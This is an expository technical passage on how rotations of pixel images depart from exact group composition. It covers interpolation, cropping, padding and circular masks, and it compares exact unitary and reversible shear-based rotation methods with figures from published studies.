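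Blu and colleagues propose a rule that lacks this symmetry, so its weights differ between the two sides of a pixel. They draw the line segments between points shifted by about a fifth of a pixel from the pixel centres, with heights chosen so that the result still passes through the pixel values. This sharpens the image noticeably, but a quarter turn now composes exactly only when it follows the other rotation, not when it comes first. Nearest-neighbour rounding has a smaller version of the same defect at positions exactly halfway between pixels, where the program must round to one side.

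With symmetric weights, interpolating a rotation by 130 degrees gives the same output as combining an exact quarter turn with an interpolated rotation by 40 degrees. Adding a quarter turn to α or β also leaves the size of the composition error unchanged, so it is enough to study angles between 0 and 90 degrees.

### How the interpolation rules compare

Bilinear interpolation is one of a family of rules that differ in how many pixels they consult and how they weight them.

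*Bicubic* interpolation usually means Keys's rule, which gives some of its sixteen pixels negative weights. These weights let it restore a peak that lies between pixel centres, but they can also push values beyond the original range and produce faint ripples beside sharp edges. The rule has an adjustable parameter and is most accurate when this is set to −1/2.

A *cubic spline* joins cubic pieces as smoothly as possible. A filter first turns the pixel values into coefficients, and each output pixel then also depends on only sixteen of them. Some programs skip the filter and use the pixel values as coefficients, which blurs the image even at the pixel centres. Thévenaz and colleagues complain in their survey that most image-processing textbooks wrongly blame the spline for this blur.

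*Sinc* interpolation weights a pixel at distance t along each axis by sin(πt)/(πt). It is the ideal rule in sampling theory and uses every pixel in the grid.

Interpolation rules are commonly ranked by how fast the error shrinks when the same scene is photographed with finer pixels. According to *Interpolation Revisited* (Thévenaz, Blu and Unser, 2000), the error for a smooth image behaves like C h^L as the pixel spacing h tends to zero, where C depends on the rule and on the image's derivative of order L. L is called the rule's *approximation order*. Apart from technical conditions, a rule has order L exactly when it reproduces all polynomials of degree up to L − 1. Linear interpolation has order 2. For example, if the parabola x² is sampled at spacing h, the straight line between two neighboring samples exceeds it by h² a(1 − a) at a fraction a of the way across, which is at most h²/4.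 The cubic spline has order 4, so halving a small pixel spacing divides its error by about 16, compared with about 4 for linear interpolation.

The composition error shrinks at the same rate. If x consists of samples of a smooth scene, J x differs from the scene by an amount of order h^L, and the image that J rebuilds after the first rotation differs from the rotated scene by the same order. The composition law holds exactly for polynomials of total degree up to L − 1, since rotating such a polynomial gives another of the same degree.

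In their survey, Thévenaz and colleagues measured the accumulated error by rotating two test images fifteen times by 24 degrees, each time starting from the previous output. The rotations add up to 360 degrees, so a group action would return the original image, and any remaining difference is composition error. They calculated in floating-point numbers to avoid rounding to grey levels and compared only the central square to limit the influence of the borders. One image was a pattern of concentric rings, finest in the middle, and the other was a standard test photograph, 512 pixels on a side. The table converts their signal-to-noise ratios into the length of the error as a percentage of the length of the image.

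| Rule | Highest degree reproduced | Error falls like | Rings | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 (constants) | h | 56% | 11.8% |
| Bilinear | 1 | h² | 44% | 8.0% |
| Bicubic (Keys, −1/2) | 2 | h³ | 18% | 3.9% |
| Cubic spline | 3 | h⁴ | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Spline of degree 7 | 7 | h⁸ | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Sinc, tapered to 6 pixels per axis | none | does not vanish | 12% | 11% |

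The first five rows are in the order the theory predicts for both images. Higher degrees help much less on the photograph, because the error law assumes smooth brightness and photographs contain many edges. The cubic spline took less than three times as long as the bilinear rule.

The shortened sinc does badly because its weights do not add up to exactly 1 at every position. A uniform grey area comes out slightly too light or too dark, and the drift grows with each rotation. Cutting the sinc off at six pixels without tapering it left an error about five times as large as the image. Interpolation with the full sinc does far better. In *Convolution-Based Interpolation for Fast, High-Quality Rotation of Images*, Unser, Thévenaz and Yaroslavsky break each rotation into one-dimensional shifts, and they report the best quality when they use a Fourier transform to carry out the shifts with the full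 sinc. *Spline and Sinc Signal Interpolations in Image Geometrical Transforms* (Kober, Unser and Yaroslavsky, 1994) also reports much lower errors after rotation for splines and sinc than for nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation.

Many of the same people wrote these comparisons, and they developed many of the spline methods they recommend. Thévenaz and colleagues acknowledge that two test images are few and that a measure closer to human vision might rank the rules differently. The inferiority of the bilinear rule is more certain, because it follows from the averaging. Even so, a remedy can take little computation. In the same fifteen-rotation test, Blu and colleagues' shifted linear rule gave a picture of about the same quality as the Keys rule. Their online demonstration moves the centre of rotation by a fraction of a pixel at each step, so that users who choose 90 degrees do not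 get a perfect result from any rule.

### Images that rotate exactly on an infinite grid

Sinc interpolation obeys the composition law at every angle for a certain class of arrays. A continuous image is a sum of waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. A grid with spacing 1 can represent a wave faithfully if both frequencies are at most half a cycle per pixel in absolute value. These waves fill a square of side 1 in the frequency plane. An image with no frequencies outside this square is *band-limited*, and sinc interpolation recovers it perfectly from its samples.

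Rotating an image rotates its frequencies by the same angle. The disc of radius 1/2 inscribed in the square of frequencies that the pixel grid can represent maps onto itself under every rotation, though the square does not. If all the frequencies of the interpolated image J x lie in this disc, so do those of the rotated image R_β J x. Sampling R_β J x and interpolating again then returns it unchanged, so the composition error is zero. On such arrays x, the pixel rotations with sinc interpolation form an exact action of SO(2).

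The problem comes from the frequencies between the disc and the square, which cover about 21 per cent of the square's area. The finest checkerboard pattern has its frequencies at the square's corners. After a turn of 45 degrees, it consists of horizontal and vertical waves with a period of 1.41 pixels, too short for the grid to represent. Samples of such a wave are identical to those of a wave with a period of 3.41 pixels, so the interpolation rule reconstructs the longer wave instead, an effect called *aliasing*.

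The only finite image in the exact class is a completely black one. The frequency content of a finite array is a finite sum of complex exponentials, one for each non-zero pixel, and such a sum cannot be zero throughout a region, such as a corner of the frequency square, unless it is zero everywhere. So every other finite image has some energy in the corners, even when all the pixels beyond its frame are known to be zero. Thévenaz and colleagues mention the corresponding fact for continuous images, that no non-zero function is both band-limited and confined to a finite area.

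With sinc interpolation on the infinite grid, two turns of 45 degrees leave 0.783 of the single bright pixel's value at (0, 1). The first turn moves 17.2 per cent of the pixel's frequencies outside the frequency square. These fold back as aliases and cancel part of the 0.828 that would otherwise remain at the peak. The Keys rule leaves 0.569, and bilinear weights leave 0.379. Nearest-neighbour rotation leaves the full 1 but also puts a second copy at (0, 2).

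Interpolating a real photograph also introduces error because a camera records no samples beyond its frame. Simon and Morel (2015), in *Influence of Unknown Exterior Samples on Interpolated Values for Band-limited Images*, observe that sampling theory gives an adequate answer only if infinitely many samples are available. They argue that as image quality improves, the error from the missing samples will stop being negligible compared with aliasing and the rounding of grey levels.

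### Resampling once

All of this error comes from the J S between successive rotations. A program that still has the original array can avoid it by first adding the angles, or multiplying the corresponding matrices, and interpolating only at the end. In the fifteen-rotation test, the product of the matrices is the identity, so the program would return the original image.

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. With few training images, the discriminator memorises them, and to prevent this the system randomly transforms every image the discriminator receives. Interpolation removes fine detail, which could make it harder for the discriminator to detect errors in single pixels.

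The program therefore stores each transformation as a 3 by 3 matrix. Each point gets a third coordinate, always 1, so that shifts can also be written as matrix products. The program multiplies up to two rotations, two scalings, several shifts and a possible flip into one matrix, then resamples the image once. Karras and colleagues treat flips, quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels as a separate group, since these only copy pixels and need no blending. For the rest, the program first enlarges the image to a finer grid and interpolates there with bilinear weights. The enlargement uses a filter chosen so that enlarging and then shrinking gives back the same image, and a transformation that does nothing leaves every pixel unchanged.

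Matrices compose exactly, apart from tiny rounding errors, so the combined transformation obeys the group law even though the pixel operation does not. The single interpolation at the end still loses some detail. The method also requires the original array and a record of every transformation so far. If a program receives an image that someone has already rotated and saved, J S has already acted on it, and the next rotation adds a composition error.

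## Cropped corners and padding

The composition errors in the previous section came from interpolation alone, because the grid there was infinite. A stored image has a frame, and a square image loses its corners as it rotates inside a frame of the same size. This would happen even with perfect interpolation, so the loss is simplest to study on continuous images that fill the frame.

### How much leaves the frame

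Let the frame have side N, and take θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The rotated picture's four corners stick out of the frame. Each protruding piece is a right triangle whose hypotenuse lies on an edge of the frame. The part that stays inside is an octagon, with four sides on the frame's edges and four on the picture's edges. Reflecting across the line through the centre at angle θ/2 swaps the frame with the rotated picture, and quarter turns leave both unchanged, so all eight sides have the same length h.

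The legs of each triangle are h cos θ and h sin θ. An edge of the picture consists of a leg of one triangle, a side of the octagon and a leg of the next triangle, which gives

h cos θ + h + h sin θ = N, so h = N/(1 + cos θ + sin θ).

Together the four triangles have area 2h² cos θ sin θ. Because 2 cos θ sin θ = (cos θ + sin θ)² − 1, dividing by N² gives the share of the picture that leaves the frame:

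(cos θ + sin θ − 1)/(cos θ + sin θ + 1).

Rotating a square image about its centre within a fixed frame pushes 0.9 per cent of its area out of the frame at 1 degree, 7.3 per cent at 10 degrees, 15.5 per cent at 30 degrees and a maximum of 17.2 per cent at 45 degrees. On a 5 by 5 array, a 45-degree turn pushes out the four corner pixels, or 16 per cent of the total.

### Two turns of 45 degrees and one quarter turn

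A quarter turn takes a detail near the top right corner, at (0.45N, 0.45N), to (−0.45N, 0.45N), which is still in the frame. A 45-degree turn takes it to (0, 0.64N), above the top edge at 0.5N, so the program discards it. After a second 45-degree turn, the detail should appear at (−0.45N, 0.45N), but the program computes that pixel from (0, 0.64N) in the intermediate picture, where there is only padding. Two 45-degree turns therefore leave the picture's four corners blank, while a single quarter turn keeps the whole picture.

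Rotating by 45 degrees and then by −45 degrees returns the picture to its original position without its corners. Two pictures that differ only in those corners give the same output after the first rotation, so no later operation can recover the corners. Very small angles are an exception on a pixel array, because the corner pixel moves by much less than one pixel and still contributes to the value at its old position.

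Each further rotation by a new angle crops the image again, until little more than the circle inscribed in the frame remains. Thévenaz and colleagues compared interpolation rules by rotating images 15 times by 24 degrees, which leaves a 60-sided polygon covering 78.6 per cent of the frame, compared with 78.5 per cent for the circle.

### Padding rules

The padding rule determines which numbers fill the empty corners. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, illustrates the available rules on a row of four pixels with values a, b, c, d. The table lists the values each rule puts to the right of d.

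| Rule | Values beyond the edge |
|---|---|
| Constant | k k k k, for a fixed k |
| Edge (SciPy's "nearest") | d d d d |
| Reflect | d c b a |
| Mirror, a variant of reflect | c b a |
| Wrap (SciPy's "grid-wrap") | a b c d |

Padding values come from the array itself or from a constant the user chose, so they can't include anything that an earlier rotation removed. They also don't save the corners within a single rotation. The positions that the program looks up outside the frame all lie beyond the middle stretch of an edge, where the octagon touches it. The edge rule copies the pixels on that stretch, and reflection copies the picture just inside it. Both rules therefore duplicate content that is already in the output, not the corners that the rotation cuts off.

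At 45 degrees, wrapping also copies only content that stays in the frame. At 10 degrees, it copies part of the corners that leave the frame, but puts this content on the opposite side of the picture, and the next rotation turns it as if it belonged there. Wrapping misses the tips of the corners at every angle except quarter turns.

Even constant padding has two versions in SciPy. The "constant" mode does not interpolate beyond the edge of the input, whereas "grid-constant" blends the outermost pixels with the constant. In the 4 by 4 example from the first section, the corner pixel's value is sampled about half a pixel outside the last column. The image contributes about 45 per cent of the interpolation weight there under "grid-constant" and none under "constant". A description of an experiment that mentions only "zero padding" therefore does not determine the rotated array.

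Reflection padding often looks the most natural. For a traffic sign, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), a paper on proving classifiers robust to changes of camera position, calls it a plausible extension of the background texture. The paper also notes that padding adds signal that was not in the original image. A physically rotated camera would instead record new parts of the scene.

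### Enlarging the canvas

A program can avoid cropping by making the output array large enough for the whole rotated picture, as SciPy's rotation function does by default. For an N by N image, the new side is N(cos θ + sin θ), so in SciPy's example a 512 by 512 photograph becomes 724 by 724 after a 45-degree rotation.

Enlarging the canvas to fit the rotated image avoids cropping, but the composition law then fails because the array sizes differ. Each 45-degree turn multiplies the side by 1.414, so two turns take a 512 by 512 image to 1024 by 1024, while a single quarter turn leaves the side at 512. Turning by 45 degrees and back also gives 1024, because no rotation shrinks the canvas. The canvas grows more when a quarter turn is split into more steps. Ninety turns of 1 degree enlarge the side about 4.7 times, so the original picture fills less than 5 per cent of the array. As the steps become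 finer, the factor approaches e^(π/2), about 4.8.

Padding once, before any rotation, works better. If the first canvas has side 1.414N, the picture lies inside the circle inscribed in the canvas, and no rotation moves anything out of that circle, so the canvas can keep its size. It has twice as many pixels as the original image, half of them black. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a "black canvas" of this sort to test whether small rotations and shifts fool image classifiers. They show images that change a classifier's answer with this canvas, with the usual cropping and black fill, and with reflection padding, so lost corners cannot be the only reason for such errors.

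### Partial actions

Mathematicians have an exact description of what cropping leaves intact. A *partial action* assigns to each group element a map that may be defined on only part of the set. Batista (2016), in *Partial actions*, a survey of the subject, gives the conditions, which amount to the following:

- The identity element's map is defined everywhere and does nothing.
- The map of g is a bijection from its domain to the domain of the map of g⁻¹.
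- Wherever one can apply the map of h and then the map of g, the map of gh is also defined and gives the same result.

An ordinary action on a large set gives a partial action on any subset when each map is restricted to the points that start and end in the subset. Batista adds that every partial action on a set arises in this way from an action on some larger set.

For images, the subset is the frame D and the larger set is the plane. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) describes this restriction for rotations, shifts and reflections of the plane. A motion g becomes a map from D ∩ g⁻¹D, the points it keeps in the frame, to D ∩ gD, the places where they land. For a 45-degree turn, both regions are the same octagon. Two such turns in a row are defined only on the octagon, where they agree with the quarter turn, but the quarter turn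 is defined on the whole square. Turning back returns the points that stayed in the frame to their original places but does not recover the points that left it.

A program can follow this description by storing a mask that marks which positions hold real content. Two results that should be equal then agree wherever both have content, apart from interpolation error. Padding fills the unknown positions with numbers, so the maps are defined everywhere, but the composition law no longer holds at those positions.

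Partial actions account only for cropping. The nearest-neighbour rotation from the 3-4-5 triangle violates the third condition well inside the frame, because applying it twice can send a pixel to a different place than rotating once by double the angle.

Ibort and colleagues use the idea to design neural network layers for bounded images. A single layer can respect every partial motion exactly. In a stack, the intermediate layers also read points that the motion carries out of the frame, so the stack respects the motion exactly only on a smaller region. If each of n layers reads pixels up to a distance r away, the region shrinks by ⌊n/2⌋ r at its boundary, which is 5 pixels for ten layers that each read up to one pixel away. The region does not shrink for motions that map the whole frame to itself, such as quarter turns of a square.

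### Padding reveals the angle

Padding also marks a picture as rotated. The blank triangle in each corner of the output has legs h cos θ and h sin θ along the frame's edges, where h is its hypotenuse, so the second leg divided by the first is tan θ. On a 32 by 32 image turned by 30 degrees, the legs are 11.7 and 6.8 pixels long. The angle can be found from these lengths alone, up to a quarter turn. Edge padding leaves streaks and reflection padding leaves mirror lines, both tilted by θ.

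Cropped corners and padding matter most when a network has to predict the angle. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained networks to predict how far a photograph had been turned. The task needs no human labels, and they hoped that solving it would require a network to learn what objects look like. They chose the four quarter turns partly because flips and transpositions of the array produce them without leaving easily detectable traces. People also usually hold cameras upright, so the correct answer is rarely ambiguous.

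Gidaris and colleagues also tried all eight multiples of 45 degrees. They cropped each rotated picture to a central square without empty areas, because such areas "can easily indicate the image rotation". They then used the learned features to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Accuracy was 88.51 per cent with eight angles and 89.06 per cent with four. The researchers believe that the eight angles were harder to tell apart and that the extra rotations may have left artefacts. A gap of half a percentage point cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the test does not measure the effect of empty corners, since the networks never saw them.

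There is better evidence that networks use traces of processing in general. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, also cropped away the empty areas before training networks to estimate angles, and found that a much fainter cue remained. JPEG files store a photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a slight grid in the decoded image, and rotating the photograph rotates the grid too. One network had an average error of 2.84 degrees on the rotated and cropped images. When Woehrer saved the same test images again as JPEGs, which added an upright grid over the rotated one, the error rose to 24.45 degrees.

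Woehrer used two controls to identify the grid as the cue. In the first, he showed the network pure noise, which has no correct orientation. Ignoring errors of whole quarter turns, 11.1 per cent of its answers would fall within 5 degrees of the applied angle by chance. The network reached 12.9 per cent on noise without a grid and 96.1 per cent on noise that he had given a grid by heavy JPEG compression before rotating it. In the second, he stamped a grid onto photographs at 20 degrees to their content. Two networks followed the grid on 97 per cent of the images but still chose the right quadrant on about 90 per cent, so they took the rough orientation from the content and the fine angle from the grid.

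The effect depended on how the network gave its answer and on the amount of training data. Networks that chose among one-degree bins relied heavily on the grid, while those that output the angle as coordinates on a circle lost at most 1.2 degrees. With about 1,500 training images instead of 83,000, no network collapsed. A sharp-edged black wedge is presumably easier to learn from than a JPEG grid, but Woehrer removed the wedges and did not test them.

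Such shortcuts can spoil what a network learns. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* trained a network on the same task with four quarter turns, using CIFAR-10 images with added marks that gave away the direction. The resulting features did poorly on later tasks. This shows the effect of a strong cue, but exact quarter turns of ordinary images contain no such marks.

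*Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) provides evidence on the other side. It trains a network to predict an image's angle so that a program can turn the image upright before classifying it. To rule out traces of the rotation software, the researchers printed photographs, turned the paper in steps of 30 degrees and photographed it again. They conclude that the network had learned to predict the angle from the image content. The published pictures show two prints. These are enough to show that the network can work without software traces, but not that it ignores them when they are present.

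### The circular mask

A *circular mask* sets every pixel outside the largest centred circle to a fixed value, usually black. Every rotation maps the circle onto itself, so no image content crosses its edge. Rotation is therefore an exact group action on continuous images that are black outside the circle, and it produces no new wedges. escnn, a software library for rotation-equivariant networks, includes a mask for this reason. Its documentation explains that a rotation would discard the corner pixels anyway, and that a network that uses them can lose its guaranteed equivariance because the rotated and unrotated inputs contain different information.

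Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, masked their test images when measuring how accuracy changes with the angle. Artefacts in the corners lowered accuracy by themselves, so without the mask the effect of the padding would have been mixed with that of the rotation. They also masked the training images, because otherwise the black surround would have been new to the network at test time.

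A circular mask inscribed in the image discards 1 − π/4 of the area, or 21.5 per cent, even when the rotation is tiny. That is more than any single rotation moves out of the frame, but cropping to an upright square without padding usually discards even more. For an N × N image rotated by an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the largest such square has side N/(cos θ + sin θ).

| Angle | Picture cut off by the frame | Canvas side if nothing is cut | Picture left in the largest padding-free square | Picture left in the circle |
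|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.9% | 1.02N | 96.6% | 78.5% |
| 10° | 7.3% | 1.16N | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| 30° | 15.5% | 1.37N | 53.6% | 78.5% |
| 45° | 17.2% | 1.41N | 50.0% | 78.5% |
| 90° | 0% | N | 100% | 78.5% |

The square crop also changes size with the angle, so scaling every crop to the same size for a network magnifies the picture by up to 1.41 times. The circular crop avoids this because its size stays the same at every angle.

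Bilinear interpolation on an N by N array needs no padding if the looked-up position is at most (N−1)/2 pixels from the centre, because it then lies between pixel centres of the array. escnn uses this radius by default. On a 29 by 29 array, this radius keeps 613 of 841 pixels and discards 27 per cent, somewhat more than the figure for areas. *TSS* (2020) uses a mask in its robustness proofs so that the padding rule doesn't matter, but it keeps pixels up to half the image's shorter side from the centre, a radius half a pixel larger. With that radius on a 28 by 28 image, rotation can map the pixel at (13.5, 3.5), measured from the centre, to a position 0.45 pixels beyond the last column. Bilinear interpolation would then take 45 per cent of its value from the padding. Bicubic interpolation uses pixels farther from the looked-up position, so it needs a smaller circle.

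escnn's documentation also describes a soft edge, on which about 5 per cent of the signal remains four pixels outside the circle. The published code compares squared distances, which makes the edge almost hard. On a 29 by 29 array, a pixel one step outside the circle keeps less than 0.1 per cent of its value.

The mask does not change how interpolation works inside the circle. In the 5 by 5 example of the previous section, a mask of radius 2 would remove 12 of the 25 pixels, but the bright spot spreads only to pixels inside the circle, so two bilinear turns of 45 degrees would still reduce it from 1 to 0.379. The mask also does not remove a rotated JPEG grid, which runs through the whole picture.

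## Exact groups of pixel rotations and their costs

Interpolation, cropping and padding all break the composition law, but some rules for rotating a pixel array satisfy it. Quarter turns do, and other rules satisfy it for more angles, in some cases for all of them. These other rules lack properties that people normally expect of a rotated picture.

### Turning a ring of eight pixels

A 45-degree nearest-neighbour turn of a 3 by 3 array moves each outer pixel one place around the ring. Eight of these turns bring every pixel back to its starting place, and two make an exact quarter turn. The rotations by multiples of 45 degrees are therefore an exact action of C8, the cyclic group of order eight.

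The turn distorts the picture because it swaps corners with edge midpoints. A corner pixel is 1.41 pixels from the centre and an edge midpoint is 1 pixel away, so a plus sign becomes an X with arms 41 per cent longer. The same method works on any array with an odd side, which has a centre pixel surrounded by square rings of 8, 16, 24 and more pixels. Moving the rings by 1, 2, 3 and more places gives a 45-degree turn. The square outline of the picture stays upright when it should turn into a diamond, and this distortion doesn't shrink on larger arrays. The method can't turn a picture by 22.5 degrees, because the innermost ring would have to move by half a place.

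A circle of pixels can still turn by any angle if its brightness values may blend. *The Fourier U(2) Group and Separation of Discrete Variables* (Wolf and Vicent, 2011) studies a polar screen, whose pixels lie on circles of 1, 3, 5 and more evenly spaced points. A circle with 2ρ+1 pixels has exactly 2ρ+1 independent waves, one for each whole number m from −ρ to ρ, and wave m goes around the circle m times. Turning wave m by θ multiplies it by the phase e^(−imθ), a complex number of length one. To rotate the circle, a program can split its brightness into waves, multiply each by its phase and add them up. When θ is a whole number of steps along the circle, this shifts the brightness values from pixel to pixel without blending them.

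### Rotating a square array with phases

A square array has no circles of pixels, so it needs other patterns that a rotation multiplies by a phase. A pattern has *angular momentum* m if turning it by θ multiplies it by e^(−imθ). Wolf, Vicent, Alejandro Urzúa and colleagues in Mexico built a full set of such patterns for an N by N array from a finite version of the quantum harmonic oscillator, which models a vibrating particle. *Unitary rotation of pixellated polychromatic images* (Urzúa and Wolf, 2022) gives the fullest account of this four-step method for square arrays.

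1. Expand the image in oscillator modes. A row of N pixels has N modes, numbered from 0 to N−1, and mode n changes sign n times. For N = 3 they are (0.5, 0.707, 0.5), (−0.707, 0, 0.707) and (0.5, −0.707, 0.5). Multiplying a mode in x by a mode in y gives N² patterns, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The coefficient of each pattern is the sum, over all pixels, of the image times the pattern.
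2. Regroup the patterns by the total of their two mode numbers. In the continuous oscillator, a rotation mixes only patterns with the same total, and combinations of these have definite angular momentum. With a total of 1, for example, there is a left-to-right pattern X and a bottom-to-top pattern Y, and (X + iY)/√2 has m = 1 while (X − iY)/√2 has m = −1. The finite method borrows the combination coefficients from the continuous theory.
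3. Multiply the coefficient of each combined pattern by e^(−imθ).
4. Add up the combined patterns with their new coefficients. Patterns with m and −m are complex conjugates, so the imaginary parts cancel and a real image stays real.

Let V be the matrix whose columns are the combined patterns, V* its conjugate transpose and D_θ the diagonal matrix of phases. Then

T_θ = V D_θ V*,

T_α T_β = V D_α V* V D_β V* = V D_α D_β V* = V D_(α+β) V* = T_(α+β).

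With interpolation, the factor J S in the middle of two successive rotations breaks the composition law. Here the middle factor is V*V, which is the identity because the N² patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying phases adds their angles, so the composition law holds for every pair of angles. Setting β = −α shows that T_(−α) undoes T_α. As Krötzsch, Uriostegui and Wolf (2014) point out in *Unitary rotations in two-, three-, and D-dimensional Cartesian data arrays*, the inverse is the transposed matrix. Such matrices are called *unitary*, or *orthogonal* if they are real, and they preserve the Euclidean length of every image.

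If a 3 by 3 array is black except for a 1 at (1, 0), rotating it by 45 degrees with this method gives the following values.

| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | −0.25 | 0.604 | 0.25 |
| y = 0 | −0.104 | 0 | 0.604 |
| y = −1 | 0.25 | −0.104 | −0.25 |

This is a poor picture of a single dot turned by 45 degrees, since the two brightest pixels are the dot's original position and its position after a 90-degree turn. But a second 45-degree turn gives exactly 1 at (0, 1) and 0 everywhere else, whereas two bilinear turns give 0.379 at (0, 1).

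Published tests show the same behaviour on recognisable pictures. Krötzsch and colleagues computed the matrix for 6 degrees once and applied it 15 times to a 17 by 17 image of the letter R, for a total rotation of 90 degrees. Urzúa and Wolf (2016), in *Unitary rotation and gyration of pixelated images on rectangular screens*, rotated a letter F six times by 30 degrees and got an upside-down F made only of zeros and ones.

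### What the exact rotation does to a picture

The intermediate pictures in these tests are less clean, with ripples running parallel to sharp edges, as in the values around the dot above. In the 2016 experiment, the F on a 41 by 25 pixel array had only the values 0 and 1 before rotation, but its values ranged from −0.31 to 1.38 after a 60-degree rotation. Urzúa and Wolf report that the overshoots shrink as the array grows. Smoothing the picture beforehand also reduces them but changes the input.

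Flat areas do not stay flat either. Rotating a uniform 5 by 5 image of value 1 by 45 degrees with this method gives about 1.21 at the middle of each edge and 0.84 at the corners, whereas bilinear interpolation keeps such areas flat inside the frame. The oscillator modes do not include a constant pattern that rotation would leave unchanged. The method also discards nothing, so it cannot push corners out of the frame.

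A screen can show only values from 0 to 1, and Urzúa and Wolf compare two ways to handle values outside that range, clipping and rescaling. Clipping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which keeps the contrast but discards information. In the 3 by 3 example, clipping after the first turn leaves 0.854 at (0, 1) after the second, instead of 1. Rescaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. If the program saves the original minimum and maximum, it can reverse the rescaling before the next rotation, and the rotations then compose exactly. Rotating the rescaled picture directly gives a different result, because rescaling adds a constant and the rotation method does not preserve constants.

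For colour images, Urzúa and Wolf rescale the red, green and blue arrays together, using the extremes over all three.

The method is also slow. In general every output pixel depends on every input pixel, so the matrix for an N by N array has N⁴ entries, or a trillion for N = 1000. A greyscale image with 2,257 pixels took about 78 hours to rotate in 2016. With faster code in 2022, a 52 by 52 colour image took about 12 minutes. Krötzsch and colleagues write that no fast algorithm seems to exist, but a faster one seems to follow from the four steps. Expanding along rows and then along columns takes 2N³ multiplications, regrouping patterns with the same total takes fewer, and reversing these steps takes as many as doing them. The total is a small multiple of N³, which for N = 1000 means billions of multiplications instead of a trillion.

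### Quarter turns on arrays with an even side

Urzúa and Wolf state in their 2016 paper that on a square array this method's quarter turns just permute the pixels. This is possible when the side length N is odd, but false when N is even. The pattern with the finest detail, the product of the highest modes in x and y, is the only one with its total mode number, so it has m = 0 and the method leaves it unchanged at every angle. But its signs alternate like a checkerboard, and when N is even, a real quarter turn swaps the positive and negative squares.

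In the smallest case, a 2 by 2 array with one pixel of value 1 and the rest 0, the method's 90-degree rotation produces three pixels of value 0.5 and one of −0.5. A true quarter turn would move the 1 to the next corner. The discrepancy is easy to miss in smooth pictures because they contain little of the finest patterns.

When the side N of a square array is 2, 6, 10 and so on, no linear action by real matrices can include both a 45-degree turn and the exact quarter turn. The exact quarter turn moves the pixels in N²/4 cycles of four, each of which contributes a factor of −1 to the determinant. For these sides the number of cycles is odd, so the determinant is −1. But the composition law requires T_90 = T_45 T_45, and determinants multiply, so the determinant of T_90 must be the square of a real number, which cannot be negative.

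### Other exact rotations

Urzúa and Wolf claimed in 2022 that their algorithm is exact and also provides "the only unitary rotation coefficients" for the pixels of such a screen. The 3 by 3 array disproves the second claim. The eight pixels of its outer ring can be split into waves, as on the polar screen. A rotation multiplies each wave with m from −3 to 3 by its phase, and it leaves the centre pixel and the eighth wave, which alternates between + and −, unchanged. This gives an exact action of all rotations by orthogonal matrices, and its quarter turns are true quarter turns. At 45 degrees it sends the bright pixel at (1, 0) mostly to the corner (1, 1), which gets 0.75, whereas the oscillator method gives that corner 0.25.

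Any complete set of perpendicular patterns also gives an exact action if each pattern has a whole number m and the patterns come in conjugate pairs. The group laws hold whatever the patterns look like, so they do not single out the oscillator patterns. Published formulas differ in the m they assign to the finer patterns, which are copies of the coarser ones multiplied by a checkerboard. Krötzsch and colleagues give each copy the same m as its original, while Wolf and Vicent give it −m, which as printed makes the finer patterns turn the other way. Both choices give exact actions, but only using the same m gives true quarter turns on odd arrays.

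In 2016 Urzúa and Wolf introduced the rotation of the modes as a definition, "initially as a conjecture", with coefficients taken from the continuous oscillator. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that accepting the finite modes and these coefficients leaves little freedom in choosing the rotation. The reason to accept them is that the finite modes approach the continuous ones as the pixels become finer, so the results look increasingly like rotated pictures.

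### Three shears

A cheaper method gives up composition but keeps exact inverses. A *shear* slides each row of the image sideways by an amount proportional to its height, or each column up or down in proportion to its horizontal position. Three shears make a rotation by θ:

1. Slide the row at height y by −y tan(θ/2).
2. Slide the column at x by x sin θ.
3. Slide the rows again as in step 1.

Most of these slides are by a fraction of a pixel, so the program has to interpolate, but only along a line. In *Fully Reversible Image Rotation by 1-D Filtering*, Condat and Van De Ville choose an interpolation that changes the phase of every wave in the row but not its strength, so sliding back by the same amount restores the row exactly. Because the first and third steps are identical, undoing the three steps in reverse order is the same as running the procedure with −θ.

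The shear method of Unser, Thévenaz and Yaroslavsky interpolates with splines, which blur the image a little. Condat, Van De Ville and Forster-Heinlein (2008) explain in *Reversible, Fast, and High-Quality Grid Conversions* that this version also has an inverse, but the inverse sharpens the image and so is not the rotation by −θ.

Rounding every slide to whole pixels gives the simplest reversible version, but these rotations do not compose. For 45 degrees, tan(θ/2) is 0.414 and sin θ is 0.707. The first slide leaves the pixel at (1, 0) in place. The second moves it up by 0.707, rounded to 1, and the third moves it by −0.414, rounded to 0, so it ends at (1, 1). A second 45-degree turn moves it up to (1, 2) and then left to (0, 2), whereas a single quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1). Two turns by −45 degrees bring the pixel back from (0, 2) to (1, 0).

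Better interpolation reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. Condat and Van De Ville rotated photographs nine times by 40 degrees, a full circle, on a canvas large enough to avoid cropping. When they used shears with sinc interpolation along the rows and columns, the root-mean-square difference from the original was between 2.3 and 9.4 grey levels out of 255, depending on the photograph. With ordinary bilinear rotation, it was between 6.7 and 22. The error that remains with sinc interpolation comes from fine detail, because the shears rotate only the central part of the frequency plane correctly and move higher frequencies to the wrong places.

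Exact reversal takes little computation. Condat and Van De Ville's short filters took between 0.08 and 0.10 seconds per rotation, compared with 0.28 seconds for the bilinear rule. However, the method needs rows and columns that wrap around. Users who extend the canvas to keep the picture from wrapping and then crop it back lose reversibility.

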